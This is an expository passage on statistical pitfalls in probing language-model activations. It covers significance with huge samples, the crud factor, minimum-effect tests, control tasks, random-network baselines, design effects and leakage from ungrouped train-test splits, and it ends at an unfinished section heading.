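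The calculation also assumes that the numbers are independent. If all 768 were copies of one another, adding them up would leave the accuracy at 52%. BERT's numbers are neither independent nor copies, so a researcher has to measure how much combining them improves a probe's accuracy.

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, gives a real example of accurate prediction from weak predictors. He contrasts prediction with "attribution", by which he means assigning significance to individual variables. His data recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. He fitted each prediction algorithm to half of the men and tested it on the other 51. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among hundreds of decision trees, classified 50 of the 51 correctly. When he repeated the test with new random splits, it most often made two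 errors. He then tried boosting, which adds up many simple rules, each splitting the men into two groups at a single threshold. Any one of these rules would barely have brought the error rate below 50%, but 400 of them together made only two errors. Traditional methods, Efron points out, concentrate on strong individual predictors, and would make little use of rules like these.

### When data are nearly free

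More data resolves one kind of disagreement and worsens the other. In the example with 768 weak clues, using 10,000 training reviews instead of 400 raises the typical $t$ from 1 to 5 and the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 91%. About 650 of the numbers then pass the Bonferroni correction, so testing and prediction agree. But for a number with a correlation of 0.01, more reviews make the p-value smaller without improving prediction.

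Interpretability researchers are much more likely than neuroscientists to have so much data that a p-value is uninformative. To get more data, a neuroscientist often has to recruit and scan another person, while a researcher studying BERT only has to run it on another review. Running BERT on 4,000 reviews of 250 tokens each gives a million activations per layer. Tokens from the same review are not independent, so these count for less than a million separate reviews would. The table gives the p-value for a correlation of 0.01 at several sample sizes, the smallest difference between two equal classes that would be significant at 0.05, and the accuracy that difference allows.

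| Independent items | p-value when r = 0.01 | Smallest significant difference (standard deviations) | Accuracy at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 50.2% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.004 | 50.1% |

With 40 items, the threshold of 0.05 acts as a crude filter for size, because only a large difference can pass it. Researchers used to small samples may have come to rely on that filter without noticing. With a million items, even a tiny difference can pass. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, say that the usual tests lead to worse inference with large databases than with small ones. This is a fair description of what happens when people look only at whether p is below 0.05, but it is too strong if taken literally, since a larger sample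 always allows a better estimate of the effect.

### Everything correlates with everything

None of this would matter much if most associations were exactly zero. Tests on large samples would then find them not significant about 95% of the time, and a significant result would still be informative. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that associations in his field were almost never zero. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he called this the "crud factor" and wrote that in the social sciences "everything correlates to some extent with everything else".

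His main illustration was a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors completed in 1966. He and his colleague David Lykken took 15 of the variables, such as the father's occupation, birth order, religion, leisure activities and whether the student liked school, and tested every pair. All 105 associations were significant, and 101 of them had p-values below one in a million. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. In another dataset, with about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality test, including whether they liked poetry and whether they thought Lincoln was greater than Washington.

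Meehl insisted that these were facts about the people in the samples, not false positives, and that each had some true explanation, probably a complicated one. He expected to find them everywhere because any trait depends on many genetic and environmental influences, many of which are correlated with one another. Men and women would have exactly the same average on a trait only if every influence had the same average and the same effect in both sexes, or if the differences canceled out exactly, and he saw no reason to expect either.

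He then asked how often a worthless theory would pass a test. In his example, a psychologist picks a theory and two variables at random, and pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. If variables in the field have a typical correlation of 0.30, and the psychologist compares 37 people who score high on one variable with 37 who score low, the two groups will differ on the other variable by about half a standard deviation. A test will detect this difference about 64% of the time. Because the psychologist picked the direction at random, it will match the prediction in half of those cases. The theory therefore has about a one in three chance of being confirmed, where most people would assume one in twenty. With a larger sample the chance approaches one in two, because the test detects nearly every correlation but half of them are still in the wrong direction.

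The argument largely applies to film reviews too. Positive and negative reviews differ in length, vocabulary, punctuation, the genres they discuss and the actors they name. Each of BERT's activations depends on the whole text, so its average would be exactly the same in both groups only if the effects of all these differences cancelled out, and there is no reason to expect that. The same is true of a copy of BERT with random weights. Before running a study with enough reviews, a researcher can therefore usually predict that they will reject the null hypothesis that activations and labels are unrelated.

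Meehl limited his claim to correlational data, in which researchers take people as they find them. He exempted pure experiments, in which the researcher manipulates one factor and assigns people at random, and purely practical predictions, such as whether a sign on a test statistically predicts suicide risk. He objected to inferring an explanatory theory from a significant correlation. A probing study is also correlational, since the researcher collects reviews that already differ in many ways besides sentiment. "BERT encodes sentiment" is open to the same objection when someone offers it as an explanation, because it does not specify how large the association should be, and nearly any nonzero result is consistent with it.

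### Testing against a minimum effect

A test with a stricter p-value threshold is still a test against no effect at all, as Smiley, Glazier and Shoda (2023) point out in *Null regions*. Some statisticians have proposed lowering the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. This would reduce false positives, but a correlation of 0.01 in a million reviews would pass even a threshold of 0.000005.

A better response is to report an interval. Calin-Jageman and Cumming (2019), in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, explain that a 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, so it shows the test's result for all effect sizes instead of only for zero. In their example, 35 people took caffeine after studying some pictures and 38 took a placebo. The caffeine group remembered more the next day (p = 0.049), and the original report concluded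 that caffeine enhances memory consolidation. But the interval for the improvement ran from 0.2% to 62%, so the data were compatible with both a huge benefit and practically none. Calin-Jageman and Cumming would conclude only that caffeine probably does no harm to memory.

For the million reviews, the interval is narrow, but the association is tiny. The correlation lies between 0.008 and 0.012, which corresponds to an accuracy between 50.3% and 50.5%. A p-value doesn't show how wide the caffeine interval is or how small this correlation is.

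Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer don't have to use zero effect as the only null hypothesis. In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the effect lies in a range too small to matter. Smiley and colleagues call this range a null region, and their procedure simply checks whether the confidence interval lies entirely outside it. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a probe with an accuracy of 55% or less is of no interest. A probe that gets 57% of 1,000 held-out reviews right is significantly better than chance, with a p-value of about 0.00001. But its confidence interval runs from about 54% to 60%, so it fails the minimum-effect test. If the accuracy were still 57% on 10,000 reviews, the interval would be 56% to 58%, and the probe would pass. An observed accuracy of 54% could not pass with any number of reviews.

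A researcher can use the same logic to support a negative claim. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher rejects it if the whole interval falls within the range of effects too small to matter. With a million reviews, the number with a correlation of 0.01 would pass this test easily. The test would then provide strong evidence that the number is useless for telling positive reviews from negative ones, which is a more sensible use of the data than declaring the number significant.

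Smiley and colleagues trace minimum-effect tests back through work by Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors to Ronald Serlin and Daniel Lapsley's "good-enough principle". Psychologists hardly used these tests, perhaps because the original version relied on an awkward kind of $F$ test. Large studies have made such tests more necessary. Dick and colleagues, writing about a very large study of adolescent brain development, ask researchers to define the smallest effect that would interest them, compare their estimates with relevant benchmarks, and test whether the results exceed that minimum. Chén, Bodelet and colleagues (2023), in *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, defend the p-value as a useful aid to decisions, provided that people read it alongside the effect size, the design and the statistical power.

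Researchers still have to choose the minimum accuracy. This is easiest when a probe has a practical use, because its users can work out how accurate it must be to be worth running. A claim that a network encodes a concept has no such threshold, and the 55% in the example above was arbitrary. Stating the minimum before seeing the results at least stops a researcher from adjusting it to fit them.

Requiring a minimum accuracy also answers only part of Meehl's objection. He argued that background correlations are sometimes too large to ignore, and reported typical values of 0.35 to 0.40 between the scales of one personality test. Even a correlation of 0.30 between a single number and a label gives a difference of 0.63 standard deviations and an accuracy of 62%. That would comfortably pass a minimum of 55% on held-out data, and the cause could still be the length of the reviews.

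## What should a probe's accuracy be compared with?

If a probe classifies 80% of held-out film reviews correctly, that is well above chance when half of the reviews are positive, but poor when only 5% are, because calling every review negative would be right 95% of the time. A probe's accuracy therefore has to be compared with something, and guessing is usually the easiest comparison to beat. Researchers can also compare it with the accuracy of the same probe trained on shuffled labels, on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise, on the vectors that enter the network's first layer, or on the activations of a network with random weights. A probe often beats some of these and not others, so the choice of comparison determines which claim the accuracy can support.

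### Shuffled labels

Guessing gives 50% accuracy only on average, so a probe with nothing to learn may do better or worse by luck on any particular dataset. In *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013) simulated brain scans that were pure noise, labelled alternate blocks of them A and B, and tested a classifier on blocks that they had kept out of its training. The median accuracy was 50%, but accuracies of 60% to 70% were not unusual. The spread was this wide because neighbouring scans resembled one another, so there were far fewer independent items than scans. With 1,000 unrelated reviews, the spread would be much closer to the 1.6 percentage points of the coin-toss model. In both cases, a researcher has to know how much accuracy varies by luck before she can say that a probe does better than chance.

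A permutation test directly measures how much accuracy varies by chance. If $k$ of $B$ label shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(1 + k)/(B + 1)$, so 3 out of 100 gives 4/101, or about 0.04. Each shuffle requires repeating the cross-validation and any selection of layer or settings.

The formula works because, if labels and activations are unrelated, the real labels are one more random ordering. The real score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B + 1$ scores, so it has a 4/101 probability of being in the top four of 101. The added ones include the real score in the count. Without them, a researcher whose probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of 100 shuffles would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The argument also requires the items to be interchangeable, so if they are related,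 as consecutive scans are, she has to shuffle whole blocks.

### Testing the folds instead

Shuffling requires refitting the probe many times. A textbook test on the accuracies from the separate folds avoids this, but it can mislead because the folds are not independent. In ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 reviews, for example, any two of the ten probes share 800 of their 900 training reviews. Schreiber and Krekelberg tried such tests on their noise datasets. A t-test of whether the average fold accuracy differed from 50% gave too many false positives. A binomial test that treated 15 test blocks as 15 coin tosses found no significant results in 1,000 datasets, but when they tested each block ten times, paired with different blocks of the other class, and counted 150 tosses, 16% of the noise datasets came out significant.

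Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, studied the related problem of comparing two models, which probing researchers face when they compare two layers, or a trained network and a random one, on the same folds. The team examined 210 papers in leading journals that reported significance tests on cross-validation scores, and 204 used a test that wrongly assumed the folds were independent. Its members, who include Bzdok, say they made the same mistake in earlier work. In simulations with two models built to be equally good, the paired t-test found a significant difference about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times with new splits, a common way to get a more stable estimate, raised the rate to 77%.

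A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. The ordinary test divides the average difference between the models, $\bar{d}$, by $s\sqrt{1/J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ fold differences. A common correction adds a term for the overlap:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

For one ten-fold run, $J$ is 10 and the extra term is 1/9, which makes the corrected standard error 1.45 times as large as the ordinary one. With 30 repetitions, $J$ is 300. The ordinary standard error shrinks as if the researcher had collected 30 times as much data, and the corrected one is 5.9 times as large. If the correction were exactly right, the ordinary test would give false positives about 15% of the time with one run and 74% with 30 repetitions, close to what the simulations found.

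The correction assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of the data in each test fold, which may be wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a test called SHARP, which estimates the correlation. It splits the data into random halves, cross-validates separately within each, and repeats this with new halves. They also accept a single split into training and test data if the sample is not small. That is probably the best option for language models, since text is easy to obtain. A researcher can fit both probes on one training set and compare them on one large test set of unrelated texts, and an ordinary paired test is then valid.

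The overlap does not make the accuracies themselves wrong. As Zeng and colleagues stress, it distorts the estimate of uncertainty, and a large difference may well remain significant under a better test.

### Control tasks

Activations usually make it easy to tell which word the network is processing, so a probe trained to predict parts of speech could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Its held-out accuracy would be high, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A comparison with shuffled labels would not reveal this memorisation, because shuffling gives "table" a random label each time it occurs, which leaves no consistent label to memorise.

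Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a comparison that does. For each distinct word they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of the word. If "table" drew "adverb", then every "table" in the data was an adverb. A probe can predict such tags in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined

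$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task},$$

and regarded a probe as informative about the network only if its selectivity was high.

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones right, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone would not have shown this difference. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the larger probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

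Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors as ELMo. The table gives the results for linear probes.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer has the highest accuracy, but the second has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may be slightly more accurate only because they can identify the word more easily there.

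Others soon criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, which would be a poor model of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe, a trained prompt added to the language model, got about 94% of the real tags right and 74% of the random ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The explanation is that the activations encode the identity of each word, which determines its random tag. Control tasks wrongly assume that the activations cannot encode random tags and that only the probe can learn them. Accuracy on a control task depends on the network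 as well as on the probe, as the table shows, since the probe is the same in all three rows.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline but describes them only as random labels. It omits the important detail that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. The method depends on this repetition, so it does not carry over to whole film reviews. No review occurs twice, so memorising random labels for some reviews does not help with others, and the control task is equivalent to shuffling the labels.

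Some probes have little capacity to memorise. For example, a researcher can subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another and apply the resulting direction unchanged to new data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with both shuffled labels and random directions. The scores from these two controls differed more in spread than in average, so a fixed margin over the average would have been a harder test against one control than the other. The study therefore measures each result in units of the control's own spread.

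### What the words alone can do

A researcher can also measure directly how much the words reveal, by fitting the probe to the network's input embeddings. These are the vectors that the network looks up for each token before the first layer, and they take no account of context. For a review of $n$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, a linear probe on their average computes

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot e_i.$$

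In effect, the probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. It works like a list of positive and negative words, so it cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". If a probe at the sixth layer does no better than this one, its accuracy is no evidence that the first six layers contributed anything to representing sentiment.

Training also shapes the embeddings. It may well place "superb" near "wonderful", so that a probe trained on one word can classify the other. To find out what training as a whole contributed, the researcher has to randomise the embeddings as well as the other weights. Even then, each word keeps a distinct vector. In 768 dimensions, a probe could give any scores to any 768 words with random vectors. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so the probe could not set every score freely, but a few dozen strongly worded tokens would be enough to beat guessing.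 Random layers scramble these vectors but do not necessarily erase them. A probe on a random network can therefore beat both guessing and shuffled labels for reasons unrelated to the network's training.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

A well-known warning about missing comparisons comes from neuroimaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been experiencing.

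They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, using a threshold of 0.001 and no correction for multiple comparisons. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance if the voxels were independent, but the team had blurred the images, as is usual, which makes false positives occur in clusters. When they applied either of two standard corrections, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

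Every major software package already included the corrections. For the journal version, Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found that between 60% and 75% of the papers in each had used one. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had used one.

### BERT with random weights

Maxime Méloux and colleagues named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after the fish. They first released it in December 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. In their opening example, they ran a BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from IMDb. At each layer, they tested the main directions of variation one at a time, and some correlated significantly with sentiment.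 They concede that these correlations would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and call this the easy case.

The harder case is a probe whose accuracy is far above chance but no higher than on a random network. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help, because the association is real. A random BERT still receives the text, whereas the salmon's brain received no information about the photographs. Other researchers have reported apparently interpretable features from sparse autoencoders trained on random networks. To address this problem, Méloux and colleagues take their null scores from $B$ randomised networks instead of from shuffled labels. They tried this on three probing tasks, using ten-fold cross-validation and $B = 100$ for each.

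The first task was to classify 1,000 sentences from IMDb as positive or negative, with a linear probe at every layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between trained and random networks did widen towards the later layers. The wide margin over guessing, which many papers would have reported on its own, is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. Showing that training made no difference would require an equivalence test, and 1,000 sentences may be too few for one.

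For the second task, they predicted the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only those layers gave higher accuracy than the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

The third task followed up a claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models represent space and time. Méloux and colleagues averaged the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, over the tokens of each place name. From these averages they predicted latitude and longitude with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. This time they randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The early trained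 layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the final trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above the null.

Much of the geography that a probe can read from Pythia is therefore already present in the embeddings, before the first layer. The embeddings are learned in training, but their contribution counts against describing the result as a map that the network works out layer by layer. The final layers hold more than random layers would pass on, but the gap of 25 standard deviations is a poor measure of how much more. It is large partly because the random networks' scores vary so little. If the gap in $R^2$ were 0.1, for instance, the standard deviation of those scores would be only 0.004.

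### How many random networks are enough?

Méloux and colleagues note that the test is valid for any number of random networks, and that 20 are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. This is correct for a single test. But a researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however accurate its probe. She needs

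$$\frac{1}{B + 1} \le \frac{0.05}{12}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad B \ge 239.$$

The middle layers that beat the null for parts of speech must therefore have done so without this correction. Since some layers did pass with 100 networks, the small number of networks does not explain why no layer passed in the sentiment experiment.

The researcher can avoid running 239 networks by recording only the best layer's score for each of the 100 random networks and comparing the trained network's best score with those 100 maximums. This is a single test, so 100 networks are plenty, and it accounts for the luck involved in choosing the best layer. Some layers may be easier to read than others even with random weights, so she should first express each score relative to the random networks' scores at the same layer.

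For very large models, even 100 runs could take a lot of compute. Méloux and colleagues list some null models that need less, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels, or applying a random rotation to the activations at the layer in question. Which one is suitable depends on the claim being tested. A rotation $R$ is useless as a null model for an ordinary linear probe with weights $w$ and activations $h$, because $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$, so rotating the weights to match gives exactly the same score as before. Rotation would be a sensible comparison for a claim that individual neurons stand for concepts, because it mixes the neurons together.

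They also write that with fully randomised weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain", which is slightly too strong, because a test at the 0.05 level still gives a false positive for up to one random network in 20.

### When a trained network does no better than a random one

One objection is that this comparison is unfair, because a random network keeps real information about its input. A trained network could hold the same information and still fail the test, so it would be a mistake to read "not distinguishable from random" as "BERT does not encode sentiment."

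Méloux and colleagues also regard the trained network's improvement over a random one as the quantity of interest. In the part-of-speech experiment, they write, the layers that failed still contain the information, much of which is linearly available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random network, instead of with guessing, separates what the trained network computed from what was already in the input. They add that a concept no linear probe could read from the tokens would be a useful contrast.

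That answer holds for claims about what a network has learned. For the weaker claim that sentiment is decodable, the proper comparison is a probe trained on shuffled labels, and the probe trained on BERT with the real labels is more accurate than that.

Even for claims about learning, a tie in accuracy is weak evidence that nothing was learned. In Hewitt and Liang's table, a probe on the second layer of ELMo beats one on the untrained network by only 0.3 percentage points on real tags, but does about ten points worse on random tags. The probe on ELMo has more trouble exploiting the identity of the word, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it must reach the same accuracy on real tags by relying on something that ELMo learned. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, in which untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones at part-of-speech tagging until the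 researchers cut the probe's training data, and then did clearly worse. A probe needs plenty of examples to memorise a tag for nearly every word. A researcher who finds a tie should therefore repeat the comparison with less training data before concluding anything from it.

### Better methods, or useful ones

Some researchers would reply that these failures are specific to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the fixes so far, including smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case, and that recognising this would make them easier to apply consistently. This is persuasive for those two examples, but less so for another on their list, amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept from the activations and observe whether the network's behaviour changes. That is a different experiment,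 which statistical analysis of a probe's accuracy could not replace.

They themselves consider beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may do so. Their toy example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves every output correct, so "the network works through unit A" and "the network works through unit B" fit its behaviour equally well. To rule out both, a researcher has to intervene on one unit at a time. If she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes, which can't be explained by B alone. Setting B to 1 instead also changes the output, which can't be explained by A alone.

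Others would judge an interpretability method by whether it is useful and not worry about null models. Méloux and colleagues share the practical outlook, but point out that a benchmark of usefulness with no null model and no estimate of uncertainty can also produce spurious findings. Judging usefulness does call for a different comparison, though. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests should check whether its probe catches more of them than a list of keywords, which takes almost no computation. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the probe would work equally well on a random network.

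## What counts as the sample when the data are tokens from one network?

Running BERT on 500 film reviews of 200 tokens each gives 100,000 activations per layer, but these are not 100,000 independent pieces of evidence. Significance tests and held-out accuracies both depend on how the researcher drew the items. The usual p-value formulas assume independent items, and cross-validation assumes that a test item is no more like the training items than a new item would be. Tokens from one review violate both assumptions because they share an author, a film and an opinion, and each token's activation depends on the tokens around it. Prompts built from one template, or questions about one person, are related in similar ways.

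### How much is another token worth?

Suppose a probe fitted on other reviews predicts the sentiment of these 500 from single tokens, and its prediction is correct for 52% of the 100,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.25/100{,}000}$, or 0.16 percentage points, and the accuracy would be 12.6 standard errors above chance.

But a probe that is right about one token of a review is probably more likely to be right about the others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its successes on any two tokens of the same review, $m$ the number of tokens in a review, and $\sigma^2$ the variance for a single token. The variance of the number of correct predictions in one review is then

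$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Leslie Kish introduced the term for surveys, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to text classifiers. The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect, and the corrected $z$ is the original $z$ divided by the square root of the design effect.

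| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | z for 52% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 12.6 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 4,785 | 2.8 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 995 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

Longer reviews would barely increase the effective sample size, which can't exceed $K/\rho$ for $K$ reviews of any length. With 500 reviews and $\rho = 0.1$, that limit is 5,000, and 200 tokens per review already give 4,785. Doubling the number of reviews would double the effective sample size. Text is plentiful enough for a researcher to make almost any p-value tiny, but only by collecting more documents.

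The correlation varies a lot, so researchers have to measure it. It is probably high for sentiment, since all the tokens of a review have the same label, and lower for parts of speech. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.90, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without a correction for such correlation, for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, which is like losing about nine-tenths of the sample. It was 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on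 RACE-H, another reading test.

Related observations can also make a comparison more precise. If a researcher compares two layers on the same reviews, an unusually hard review lowers both accuracies, and most of that effect cancels out when the researcher takes the difference. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about models that all answered the same prompts, where the design effect would have adjusted the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

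### Related items on both sides of a split

The design effect corrects only the uncertainty of an accuracy estimate. The estimate itself can still be wrong if related items fall in both the training and test sets.

Suppose the researcher tosses a coin to label each of the 500 reviews, so that there is nothing to learn, and gives all 200 tokens of a review its label. She then divides the tokens at random, half for training and half for testing, which puts about 100 tokens of every review on each side. Let BERT's 768 numbers be independent of one another, and let the tokens of a review share a tenth of the variance in each. The simple classifier that weights every number by the difference between the two class averages will then be right about held-out tokens with a probability of roughly

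$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{768 \times 0.1}{500}}\right) = \Phi(0.39) \approx 65\%.$$

The classifier succeeds because tokens from the same review have features in common. Each review's training tokens shift the classifier's weights slightly towards those features, which helps it classify that review's test tokens. With 5,000 reviews, each one would have less influence on the weights, and the accuracy would fall to about 55%. Using more tokens per review would not lower the accuracy.

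A grouped split prevents this by keeping all the tokens of a review on the same side. When each cross-validation fold consists of whole reviews, the accuracy in this example drops to 50%, as it should.

Permutation tests also have to account for which tokens come from the same review. If the researcher shuffles the labels token by token, the shuffled runs will average 50%, and her 65% will look highly significant. If she shuffles them review by review, so that all the tokens in a review still share a label, the shuffled runs will also score about 65%, and her result will no longer be significant. Where labels vary within a group, she can shuffle them inside each group instead, as *Who Gets Named* did 20,000 times within its prompts.

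### How much grouping changes real results

In studies that predict brain activity from language models, the way the data are split can change the conclusion. People in a scanner read or hear connected text, so neighbouring measurements resemble one another. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined a dataset that several earlier studies had split at random. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best under random splits, but the middle layers did best when neighbouring measurements were kept together. The two rankings of layers were strongly negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments). Under random splits, a control whose values were similar within each passage and unrelated between passages predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such studies, offers contiguous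 folds and can discard the measurements next to each fold boundary.

The effect on probes can be just as serious. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that uses a Llama model's activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question about a scientist is correct. They measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. The probe scored 0.90 when questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test sets, but 0.77 or 0.73 (the paper gives both figures) when they could not. Grouping questions by scientist may not explain the whole drop, because the random split used single test sets and the grouped split used five-fold cross-validation. But Tong and colleagues also propose a detector that removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes,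 and its score fell by only about 0.01 between the same two procedures.

Activations can also be exact copies of one another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control that should have been uninformative, in which a probe was used to distinguish two models trained on random data unrelated to the study's topic. The probe scored close to 1.0. Some responses were so short or formulaic that their average activations were identical, and random assignment to folds had put copies in both the training and test data.

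Leakage can lower a probe's score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples, one where a passage contradicted what the model had learned and one where it did not. A random split often put one example in the training data and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test data. With this split, the probe at layer 8 was right 24% of the time, far worse than guessing. Keeping each pair together raised its accuracy to 56%.

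Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors inserted into worked solutions. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models, which is good evidence that the probes were not recognising individual problems. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to predict the best possible guess about the hidden state of a process that generates symbols. The median $R^2$ was 0.986 when training and test positions were mixed, 0.970 when they came from separate stretches of a sequence, and 0.976 when the test sequences were new. For one process in one model, however, the three values were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74.

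So a reader cannot correct a published accuracy by subtracting a standard amount. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reaches this conclusion about text classifiers that sort purchases into categories. Leaking splits overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points in all 24 of its comparisons of classifiers trained on words. On two datasets, a method that copies the label of the most similar training item gained 8.6 and 8.0 points from the leak, while a fine-tuned language model gained 3.4 and 4.1.

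### Grouping at the wrong level

A grouped split works only if the groups are chosen well. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed the weights that a small Pythia model uses to score each possible next token. Every token has its own row of weights, and the probes predicted from a row whether the token belonged to a category such as animals. A random split can put variants of the same word in both training and test sets, because the vocabulary contains "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front as separate tokens. With such a split, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to the probed category had a variant in training. Grouping the variants lowered the median accuracy over 35 categories from 87.4% to 84.1%, so most of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing remained. Accuracy for the category of words for relations, which had only 24 tokens from 14 words,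 fell to exactly 50%.

In another test by He and colleagues, a network is given the question "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and a probe predicts from its last activation which number is larger. They kept both orders of a pair in the same fold, but 64 still appeared in other pairs in the training data. A probe can therefore learn a value for each number and compare the two values itself. Probes on an untrained network reached 86–89% accuracy on this and two similar tasks, and they conclude that the results do not show that the model encodes the comparison. A stricter split would keep some numbers out of the training data.

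### When the network has read the test

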